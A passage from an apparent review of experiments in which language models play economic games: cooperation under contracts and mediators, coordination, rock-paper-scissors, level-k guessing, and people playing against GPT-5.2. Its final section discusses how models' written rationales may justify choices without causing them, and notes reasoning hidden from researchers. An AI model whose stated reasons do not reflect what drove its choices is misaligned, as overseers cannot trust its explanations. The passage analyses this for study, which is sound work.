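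The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, calculated from their average payoffs. A score of 0% means they earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
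| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

When the models played a game only once, with no added arrangement, almost all defected, including those that did not reason at length. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in most games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Most models cooperated less than people do in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. The instruction to maximize points may explain some of the difference, since it sharply reduced cooperation in several models that Pal and colleagues tested.

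Contracts worked best overall, and their advantage was greatest in the public goods game, where 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Mediators were less effective partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them, even when it was in their interest.

Repetition increased cooperation much more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, although cooperation can be an equilibrium in both when the continuation probability is at least 0.5. Several models often free-rode in the first round of the public goods game. Retaliation is also less precise with two other players than with one.

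Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models with higher scores became more common. The gain from cooperation rose to at least 99% with repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2% with no arrangement. Selection favored defecting models in the single games, but when an arrangement made cooperation worthwhile, selection favored models that could take advantage of it.

Cooperation fell sharply when the models' partners changed, even though the models could see records of what their new partners had done. The models usually defected against a player who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit. Showing the models a fuller record, which in theory helps players tell a justified defection from an unjustified one, lowered cooperation further.

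Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and others in which people gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. That experiment tested whether people who had received help went on to help someone else, not how they respond to a stranger's record. In the study by Montero-Porras and colleagues, where people saw only a partner's latest move, changing partners lowered cooperation by nearly 28 percentage points. The models' cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 36 to 41 points (the gain in the table equals the cooperation rate for these payoffs). The difference between people and the models may therefore be one of degree.

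The closest human comparison for the repeated game in *CoopEval* comes from Dal Bó and Fréchette. Students cooperated in 61% of first rounds in the version of their game that exceeded the risk-dominance threshold by about as much as the *CoopEval* game, in which the models cooperated 77% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues did not test people with mediators or contracts. Gürerk's sanctioning group is partly comparable to a contract because people chose to join it, but its success depended on members who were willing to pay to punish others, while a contract takes effect automatically.

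### One-word messages

Messages are a simpler arrangement, but they aren't binding, so a player in a social dilemma can promise to cooperate and still gain by defecting. Messages should be most useful when players want to cooperate but are unsure whether the others will.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the stag hunters earn nothing and each hare hunter earns 3. A player who thinks each of the other three will independently choose the stag with probability p should join them only if 10p³ exceeds 3, so p must be above about 0.67.

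Groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3) never cooperated without messages. When each model could send one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%. Most of the words sent in cooperative rounds were "stag". Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview in a four-player public goods game with punishment. The models' contributions rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them. But the multiplier was 4, so a player got back exactly one token for each token contributed. The messages therefore didn't have to overcome any incentive to free-ride.

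The four open models also played with a multiplier of 1.6, where each contributed token returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to exploitation and punishment of players who signaled cooperation. However, the reported payoffs are doubtful. With the multiplier of 4, they report 480 tokens for full contribution with messages, which matches six rounds of play, while ten rounds should have paid 800. If the games with messages were shorter, this could account for much of the fall. The rise in contributions does not depend on these totals, and suggests messages can increase cooperation somewhat even when players lose tokens by contributing.

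## Coordinating with and outguessing an opponent

The games in this section are difficult because each player has to predict the other's choice. In a social dilemma, by contrast, players are tempted to defect even if they know what the others will do.

### Taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend their evenings together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, meeting at the football earns 10 points for the player who prefers it and 7 for the other. Meeting at the ballet reverses these payoffs, and if they go to different places, neither earns anything. People who play repeatedly often learn to take turns, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds.

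GPT-4 did not learn this. When its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose the option that gave it more points in every round. They therefore chose the same option in only five of the ten rounds, and GPT-4 scored 50 points to the program's 35. GPT-4 was just as inflexible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it never cooperated again after its partner defected once, but there this earned it points.

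When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted correctly from round five onwards. They then had it make a prediction before each choice, and it began to alternate in round five. This raised the number of successful meetings from five to eight and GPT-4's score to 71.

The same prompt helped with human partners. In an experiment, 195 people played ten rounds against either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. People coordinated more often with the second version, earned more points and were more likely to think they were playing a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not change people's scores.

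Results from later models are mixed. In the repeated games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 ended up coordinating almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports less coordination when models exchanged messages than when they did not, and large differences between models and languages. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), open models coordinated well in almost all cases when they answered directly, but when they reasoned first, one player began to insist on its own preference and coordination declined.

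Affonso used a game with the same payoffs as Akata's to test coordination in newer models. But a high coordination score would not show that players take turns, because two players who always choose football also meet every time. One finishes with 100 points and the other with 70. To find out whether newer models have overcome GPT-4's problem, researchers would need to pair them with a partner that alternates.

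### Finding an opponent's pattern

In rock-paper-scissors, players benefit from predicting their opponent's moves and from being hard to predict. In equilibrium, both choose at random and each wins a third of the rounds. A player can do better only against an opponent whose moves follow a pattern.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people from an earlier experiment. Both played 300-round games against 15 bots, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. One of the simplest played whatever would beat its own previous move, while others reacted to whether they had just won, lost or tied. The other eight bots adapted, using patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and playing to beat it. Each model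 played every bot 20 times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the bots more often than people did. Wang and colleagues chart the win rates but don't give a number for the lead. It arose partly because these models found the bots' patterns much sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. The models also did better against two bots that reacted to the previous result, while people beat those bots hardly more often than chance. Neither people nor models could exploit the most complex fixed rule.

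The adaptive bots were harder to beat. Against the two hardest, people won less than a third of the rounds, so the bots were exploiting them. The three models won slightly more than a third. The fourth model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people overall, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

The comparison tests memory as well as strategy. Before every move, the models received a complete record of the game and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round but had to remember the earlier ones. Some of the models' advantage may come from having the full record.

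### Programs that imitate the players

To investigate how the players chose their moves, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve computer programs. Each program receives the moves and points from the latest round, updates its memory and gives a probability for each move the player might make next. The search started from a program that gave all three moves the same probability, and then repeated these steps:

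1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads an existing program, along with a few others and their scores, and proposes changes.
2. The system adjusts up to ten numbers in the new program, such as how fast it learns, to fit half of the games. It tests the program on the other half, then swaps the halves and repeats the process.
3. The program gets one score for how well it predicts moves and another for how simple its code is.
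4. The scores guide the next round of changes.

The researchers ran the search separately for people and for each model, and set aside half of all games for a final test. From the programs with the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity, they chose the simplest one whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best. Random guessing scores 0.333, and the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so a large part of Gemini's play remained unpredictable. The best programs from the search still predicted every player better than a model the researchers had adapted from behavioral game theory, and at least as well as a neural network.

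All the chosen programs have two parts. One learns how many points each move tends to earn, and in every program except GPT OSS's, these estimates depend on what both players did before. The other predicts the opponent's next move from their past moves and favors the move that would beat it. The table shows the main differences.

| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent | Learns about moves it did not play | Tends to repeat its last move |
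|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move (3 numbers) | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each other move (9 numbers) | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves (27 numbers) | Yes | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move (3 numbers) | Yes | Yes |

One bot plays whatever beats its own previous move. It cycles from rock to paper to scissors, so it plays each about a third of the time, and counting its moves does little to predict the next one. A table of which move follows which soon shows that paper usually comes after rock. The program that models people can still learn to beat this bot from the points it earns, but it has to try different moves first, which fits the finding that people caught up later.

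Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models won more often because they tracked the opponent's moves in more detail, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two of the bots that gave the models their lead reacted to the previous result, which depends on both players' moves, but the larger tables contain only the opponent's moves. Being able to learn about moves they did not play could also have helped the models. After losing with rock against paper, the programs for the models can learn that scissors would have won, while the program for people learns only that rock lost.

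These programs are hypotheses about how the players chose, and other programs might fit almost as well. The one for people describes an average, so an expert may track far more than three numbers. But the predictions show a clear difference between people and models. Even after the researchers refitted its numbers, the program for people predicted the models' moves significantly worse than the models' own programs did. The models' programs were likewise significantly worse than the program for people at predicting people's moves.

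Earlier models were much weaker at this game. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study with ten-round games in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. GPT-4 picked up some patterns but still played worse than people.

### How many steps ahead

When a game is played only once, players have no earlier moves to study, so they have to imagine how the others will reason. Level-k theory describes this reasoning as a series of steps. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on.

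The programs for rock-paper-scissors are all level 1 in this sense. They predict the opponent from its past moves but do not account for the possibility that the opponent is predicting them. This may be why even the strongest models gained little against the hardest adaptive bots.

The standard test of reasoning depth is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-k player guesses

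50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. The Nash equilibrium is 0, because two-thirds of any higher average is lower than the average itself.

People usually stop after a step or two of reasoning. In Nagel's 1995 experiment, the average first guess was 36.7, according to Teo. The best guess in a large group like that would have been about 24.5, two-thirds of the average. Guessing 0 is the equilibrium choice, but it would usually lose.

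Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play this game against imaginary opponents, 50 times against people and 50 times against other AI models. All but a few models changed their guess depending on whom they were told they were playing. The table gives median guesses for the models and the mean for people.

| Player | Against people | Against AI models |
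|---|---|---|
| People (Nagel's experiment) | 36.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 |
| 21 models that distinguished between opponents | 20 | 0 |

Kim interprets the difference between opponents as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models predict that AI systems will reason further than people do, which they could have learned from their training text. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people make a similar adjustment, guessing lower against language models than against other people.

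A guess of 20 makes sense if the average will be 30. The models therefore seem to expect people to guess somewhat lower than they really do, but not to play the equilibrium. The models' guesses reflect what they believe about their opponents as well as how far they can reason.

Other studies also find that models guess lower than people. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of the game based on published experiments, and found that the models' choices were consistently more sophisticated than those of the original participants. According to a later paper's summary, Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, put reasoning models at about three levels of reasoning and people at fewer than two. But *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) places its models between levels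 0 and 1, below people. Kim's table suggests that the studies may disagree because the result depends heavily on which models the researchers choose.

A model can also guess low without having analyzed the rules. With two players, the lower number always wins because two-thirds of the average is closer to it than to the higher one, so 0 can't lose. In earlier experiments, 10% of students and 37% of professionals at economics and psychology conferences chose 0. None of the five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested identified 0 as the best choice whatever the other player did.

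### Games the models have not seen

The guessing game has appeared in decades of published research, so a model may have memorized the answer. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces one new game and changes three familiar ones, with payoffs that make each level of reasoning lead to a different move, up to level 9 or 10.

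In one of these games, two players each ask for a number of points from 50 to 70 and receive that number. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8. A level-0 player asks for 70. The best reply is 68, which earns 92, and the best reply to 68 is 66. The pattern continues down to 50 at level 10, so a player's request shows how many steps of reasoning they have taken.

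When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B chose the correct move in 71 to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short at higher levels of reasoning. Its individual steps were usually correct.

The models had more trouble working out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little randomness, accuracy was 81 to 91% in the game described above, but 10 to 18% in an auction where both players pay their bids, and below 3% in a bargaining game. Against a level-0 player, the models also often identified its move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far.

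These results help explain why the same models can look sophisticated in one game and naive in another. The models can carry out a long chain of reasoning when they know how long it should be, but they may misjudge the opponent.

People have an advantage in at least one game of this kind. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a budget among several contests. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The player with more trips to a state won it, and the player with more states won the match. More than 200 people took part, each submitting one strategy per tournament, and every strategy played every other.

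When language models also submitted strategies, people took all of the top ten places, and they did so again when there were equal numbers of strategies from models and people. In the tournament for people only, seven of the ten best strategies sent exactly 21 trips to at least one state. A player could beat an even split by sending 20 trips to each of five states, and sending 21 trips to a state beats sending 20. The successful players seem to have expected others to choose 20. Dagaev and colleagues found that reasoning at the right depth helped, while reasoning less or more deeply gave no clear advantage.

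The human players were not typical, however. They were volunteers recruited through YouTube and social media, and most came from science, technology, economics or business. The models also had no earlier moves to learn from, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where the strongest models beat people.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers sometimes use language models in place of human participants because models are cheaper and faster. In the guessing game, if every model guessed 20, the winning number would be 13.3, while it was about 24.5 for the people in Nagel's experiment. The models' deeper reasoning makes them worse substitutes for people in this game if researchers simply ask them to play.

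A model that reasons less does not necessarily match people better. Claude 3 Haiku's median guess of 33 is close to the human average, but people's guesses are spread over several levels of reasoning. Teo found that each size of Qwen 2.5 mostly guessed one or two numbers. The largest version guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting, with almost no variation. Increasing the randomness generally spread a model's guesses more widely around its usual answer, but did not produce a mixture of levels. Combining models of different sizes, with different settings and prompts, raised Teo's measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. Even with a similar spread, models and people may choose their numbers for different reasons.

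Evidence that models and people differ also comes from games without levels of reasoning. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players tried either to match each other's answers or to give different ones. Both reasoning and non-reasoning models gave matching answers at significantly different rates from people in every version of the task. Wang and colleagues conclude from rock-paper-scissors that leading models are not reliable substitutes for people in strategic decisions.

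Reasoning ability could make a model better at predicting people, even if it makes the model's own choices less human. To win against people, a player has to predict how they will choose. The 21 models in Kim's study guessed 20 against people, which implies a predicted average of about 30, closer to the human average than the models' own guesses were. Asking such a model how a group of people would choose may therefore work better than asking it to play.

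*BehaviorBench* (2026) separately tests whether models can imitate a particular person and whether they can win the guessing game against recorded human choices. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo argues that neither assigning personalities to models nor training them on human responses has yet closed the gap between models and people in strategic games. Cera Palatsi and colleagues achieved a close match with Llama 3.1 after tuning the prompt and filter, which suggests that the gap can be small in some one-shot games.

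## People and models playing each other

Most of the comparisons so far used data from people who had played each other in a separate experiment, often under different rules. When a person plays against a model, both have the same payoffs and see the same history. The result depends on how the model plays and on how people treat a partner they know is a machine. In a one-round game with simultaneous moves, people choose before seeing what the model does, so of these two factors, only the second can affect their choices. In a repeated game, they also respond to how the model has played.

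### Chatting with GPT-5.2 or with a person

The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos had four groups. In one, 54 people played GPT-5.2 without messages. Two other groups could chat with the model, one before each game and the other before every round. The fourth group chatted with another participant before every round. Everyone played seven games, for a total of 30 rounds.

| Partner | Chat | Participants | Laboratory | Participants' cooperation rate |
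|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | Birmingham | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 72 | Lancaster | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | Lancaster | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | Birmingham | 76% |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with the model than with another person. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

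The two groups that chatted every round also played in different laboratories, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with each other. A change of laboratory could explain an 8-point effect but is unlikely to explain a 35-point one. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 96 to 100% of these games, while people paired with each other did so in about 83%. Participants may have cooperated more with the model because it cooperated more with them, regardless of what they thought of machines.

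### Estimating strategies from choices

Researchers can ask a model about the same situation 50 times, as Pal and colleagues did, but they have to infer a person's strategy from the games that person plays. They usually use the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The method starts from a list of candidate strategies. Anwar and Georgalos used the five standard ones and a milder version of grim trigger that punishes for two rounds.

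The method assumes that each participant follows one strategy throughout but makes a mistake in any round with probability γ. If strategy k correctly predicts m of a participant's n choices, the probability of those choices under that strategy is

Pₖ = (1 − γ)ᵐ × γⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The researchers then look for the share π of each strategy in the population, and the value of γ, that make everyone's choices most likely. They do this by maximizing the sum, over all participants, of

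ln(π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + … + π₆P₆).

Suppose a player defects only in round four of a five-round game, and the partner defects only in round three. Tit-for-tat predicts all five of the player's choices. With γ at 0.1, close to the estimates for the groups that could chat, the probability of those choices under tit-for-tat is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Grim trigger wrongly predicts defection in round five, and always cooperate wrongly predicts cooperation in round four, so the probability under each is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066. The player's choices are therefore nine times as likely under tit-for-tat as under either of the other strategies.

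If both players had cooperated in all five rounds, every strategy except always defect would have given the same 0.59. Only rounds that follow a defection can distinguish the other five strategies, and these rounds are rare when cooperation is high. The last row of the table shows their share.

| Participants' estimated strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat once | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
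|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Rounds that follow a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 28.5% |

Chat almost eliminated unconditional defection. When people could chat every round, they mostly reciprocated with other people, while their most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was to cooperate unconditionally. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear, but the difference in unconditional cooperation is less certain (95% confidence interval: −1 to 52 points). Even against the model, strategies that punish defection made up more than half of the total.

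The label "always cooperate" may also be misleading here. When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down in this group, the person had defected first in 95% of cases, so the model's defections were mostly replies. Someone who defected once, met retaliation and went straight back to cooperating would fit "always cooperate" with one mistake better than tit-for-tat, which would have answered the retaliation with another defection. That behavior shows a willingness to repair a breach they caused, but not a willingness to tolerate exploitation.

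### How GPT-5.2 played against people

GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the model defected first in only 0.4% of those. With chat, breakdowns were less than half as common, and the model defected first in 3 to 13% of them.

After a person defected, the model retaliated for longer than people did. Without chat, it almost always retaliated, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and in about 60% of cases it was still defecting when the game ended. People retaliated in 32 to 72% of cases, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. Anwar and Georgalos connect this with the unforgiving play that Akata and colleagues found in GPT-4.

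A player that punishes for a long time may not be holding a grudge. A tit-for-tat player defects for as long as its partner does, and 40% of the people in the group without chat always defected. A grudge like GPT-4's would be estimated as grim trigger, but the estimates for GPT-5.2 in that group are 90% tit-for-tat and 8% grim trigger. These are the most reliable estimates for the model because it faced the most defections there. In the group that chatted once, the share of grim trigger was 43%, which Anwar and Georgalos attribute to the different histories the model faced.

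The model also talked about strategy far more than people did. In the chat before the game, 98% of its contributions stated a recognizable rule, such as returning to cooperation when the partner does, compared with 21% of people's. When people talked to each other, the typical message was two words long, and 3% of contributions contained a rule.

This affects one of the paper's main findings, that participants kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Those figures combine people and GPT-5.2. In the group that chatted every round, about 544 of GPT-5.2's contributions (64%) contained a threat, compared with about 14 of people's (1.6%). The finding about threats is based on 108 cases in which the partner had defected, so the model must have made at least 94 of those threats. GPT-5.2 therefore made most of the threats that were not carried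 out.

### Less cooperation with machines

Several earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had 201 people in the United States play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. Their AI player was a program that reproduced human choices, and they told participants that its developers wanted it to reason like a person. Participants cooperated 49% of the time with a person and 36% with the AI.

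Distrust of the AI does not explain the gap well. Of the participants, 59% expected a human partner to cooperate and 52% expected the AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI.

A trust game removed the uncertainty, because the second player already knew that the first had trusted them. The second player could either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. With a human partner, 75% chose the fair split, compared with 34% with the AI. Participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not the AI. The gap was small and not significant in a stag hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner lowers a player's own score. People seem to have exploited the AI for the extra money, since a wish to beat it would have led them to defect in the stag hunt too.

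People can exploit a machine without guilt when no one receives its earnings. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) removed this excuse by having an early version of ChatGPT choose on behalf of another participant, who received the money. People still cooperated less in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma when ChatGPT made the other player's decision, 49% of the time compared with 56% when the participant decided. They also trusted ChatGPT less in a trust game. Unlike the participants in the American experiment, they considered the AI less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and they cared less about an equal outcome when it made the decision.

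Their low opinion of ChatGPT was wrong in this game, because it always cooperated. With payoffs of 8, 5, 3 and 1, two people who each cooperate 56% of the time earn about 4.4 each on average. When ChatGPT plays for one of them and the other cooperates 49% of the time, the person it represents earns about 3.0 and the other about 6.5. The total is higher, but the person ChatGPT represents earns less, both because it always cooperates and because the other player cooperates less.

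Reluctance to cooperate with machines is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the same trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma, with translated instructions. The Japanese participants cooperated as much with the AI as with people, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The rules and the description of the AI were the same in both countries, so Americans' greater reluctance to cooperate with the AI must come at least partly from attitudes the Japanese participants did not share.

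### Whether conversation closes the gap

These experiments seem to conflict with the finding that people cooperate at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with another person. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that conversation explains the difference. Repetition could also explain it, because the American and ChatGPT experiments used single-round games.

Repetition alone does not seem to be enough to make people cooperate with artificial agents as much as they do with other people. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared one-round and repeated games in the same laboratory. People were equally likely to cooperate with a person and an artificial agent in one-round games, but less likely to cooperate with the agent in repeated games. They were also more likely to defect against the agent while expecting it to cooperate.

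The GPT-5.2 experiment did not test whether there was a gap for conversation to close, because no participants played each other without chat. Anwar and Georgalos copied their design from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which people cooperated with each other only 26% of the time without chat. This is far below the 49% for GPT-5.2, but each move in the earlier experiment had a 10% chance of being reversed, which makes cooperation riskier.

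The size of that extra risk follows from the payoffs. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. In the game without noise, a grim-trigger player earns 150 points on average against the first kind of partner and 68 against the second. Someone who always defects earns 105 and 85. Cooperating pays if

150q + 68(1 − q) > 105q + 85(1 − q),

which requires q to be above 17/62, or about 0.27. With the noise, q must be above 0.40. People therefore needed more confidence in each other in the earlier experiment than they needed in GPT-5.2.

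A closer comparison is the version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's game that exceeded the risk-dominance threshold by about as much as the GPT-5.2 game did. Students playing it cooperated in the first round 37% of the time in their first game and 61% of the time over the whole session. Without chat, people playing GPT-5.2 cooperated in 58% of first rounds over seven games. These rates give no sign that people cooperate much less with GPT-5.2 than with each other when they can't chat, although the two experiments were 15 years apart and used different payoffs.

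Other evidence supports the more modest claim that conversation raises cooperation with machines. Anwar and Georgalos cite research by Niszczota and others in which conversation had this effect even in one-round games. But Karpus and colleagues summarize work in which people who played with a talking robot cooperated more efficiently than groups of people did, yet still cooperated less with the robot than with each other. A decisive test would have people play the same repeated game with a person or a model, with and without chat, in one laboratory.

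### What people expect of a machine

People's expectations of a model can change how they play, even when those expectations are unrelated to how the model behaves. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player guessing game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models, and the share who guessed 0, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4% to 15%.

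Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six expected the models to reason their way to 0 and four expected them to cooperate by all choosing the same number and sharing the prize. But both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50. They were already old when the experiment took place in 2024. The students still won, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50.

Some of the drop may reflect practice, since everyone played against the models last. In one of the four sessions, participants played against students first, before they had thought about any similar game. Without that session, the difference in average guesses falls from 6 to 4 points and is no longer significant. The rise in guesses of 0 remains about as large, but with fewer students it is only marginally significant.

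People may change their behavior even when no machine makes a decision. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied people who could not use AI but knew that other members of their group might consult it. This knowledge lowered their contributions in a public goods game and their effort in a weakest-link game, where the group's result depends on whoever tries least.

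The participants expected lower contributions from others and thought lower contributions were appropriate, but the share of conditional cooperators hardly changed. People seem to have kept their rule of matching others while expecting others to contribute less. At the average rate of matching in Fischbacher and Gächter's Zurich experiment, expecting 5 tokens less from others would lower a person's own contribution by about 2 tokens.

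Dvorak and colleagues found no such effect of uncertainty. When participants did not know whether ChatGPT had made their partner's decision, they cooperated as they would with a person, although they believed many others were letting ChatGPT decide for them. The results might differ partly because ChatGPT replaced one partner's decision in a two-player game, whereas in the newer experiment AI could advise several members of a group who still made their own choices.

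Experience could correct mistaken expectations. In the group that played GPT-5.2 without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. The model had opened with cooperation from the start, so it was people who changed. They may have learned that they could trust this model, or that cooperation brings better results in a long game, as Dal Bó and Fréchette's students learned from playing each other. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected the model to do, but propose doing so next.

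## What models write before they choose

Several of the experiments described so far recorded the models' stated reasons as well as their moves. Those reasons help explain a model's behavior only if they are faithful, meaning that they report the considerations that led to the choice.

The reasons a model writes can justify a choice without causing it. Each word a language model writes can depend only on the words before it, so a reason written after a move cannot have affected that move. A reason written before the move may have had no effect either. If a model already leans towards cooperation when it reads the prompt, it may write a case for cooperating because that fits the answer it is about to give. In that case, it would have made the same move after a different rationale. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 add a complication because they write the rationale that researchers collect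 only after working through the problem in text that the company does not release.

Some reasoning traces nevertheless look faithful. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament of very short matches, Gemini cooperated only once after discussing the length of the game, and that time it had miscalculated and expected a longer match. If its calculations led to its moves, we would expect an unusual move to follow an unusual calculation, as it did here.

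### Reasons for contributing and for free-riding

In the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, copies of a model could join a group with or without sanctions, and they wrote a rationale before each decision. The researchers had GPT-4o sort each rationale into one or more of 15 categories, such as encouraging cooperation, maximizing payoffs, protecting a reputation, avoiding punishment and keeping things simple.

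They then compared the models whose groups built up high contributions with those whose groups' contributions collapsed. Arguments about encouraging cooperation were 63.4 percentage points more common among the cooperative models, and arguments about influencing or controlling the game were 38.4 points more common. Arguments based on the Nash equilibrium (32.3 points), free-riding (28.2 points) and simplicity (26.9 points) were more common among the defecting models.

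These gaps are large but weak evidence that the reasons produced the choices. The cooperative group consists of four chat models, while the defecting group is essentially o1-mini, so the gaps may also reflect differences in how these models write. Comparing the reasons o1-mini gave for high and low contributions would avoid this problem. It contributed at least 15 tokens in 24% of its decisions and 5 or fewer in 69%, so there are plenty of both.

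Some categories also nearly describe the choice itself. GPT-4o was told to label a rationale as free-riding if it showed "deliberate minimization of contributions". When a model contributes nothing, any explanation it gives will often meet that definition.

Two published rationales could both be labeled self-interested, yet they differ in both choice and reasoning. o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", while Llama 3.3 contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Only o1-mini's argument follows directly from the rules. In a group of seven, a contribution of 20 tokens returns less than 5 to the player who makes it. Llama could gain only if its generosity led others to reward it or to contribute more, which its rationale also mentions. It may have cooperated because it expected such a response, because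 it misunderstood the payoffs, or because it was inclined to contribute anyway.

Each copy also received its own reasoning from the previous five rounds, so a rationale that did not influence the first choice could still influence later ones.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

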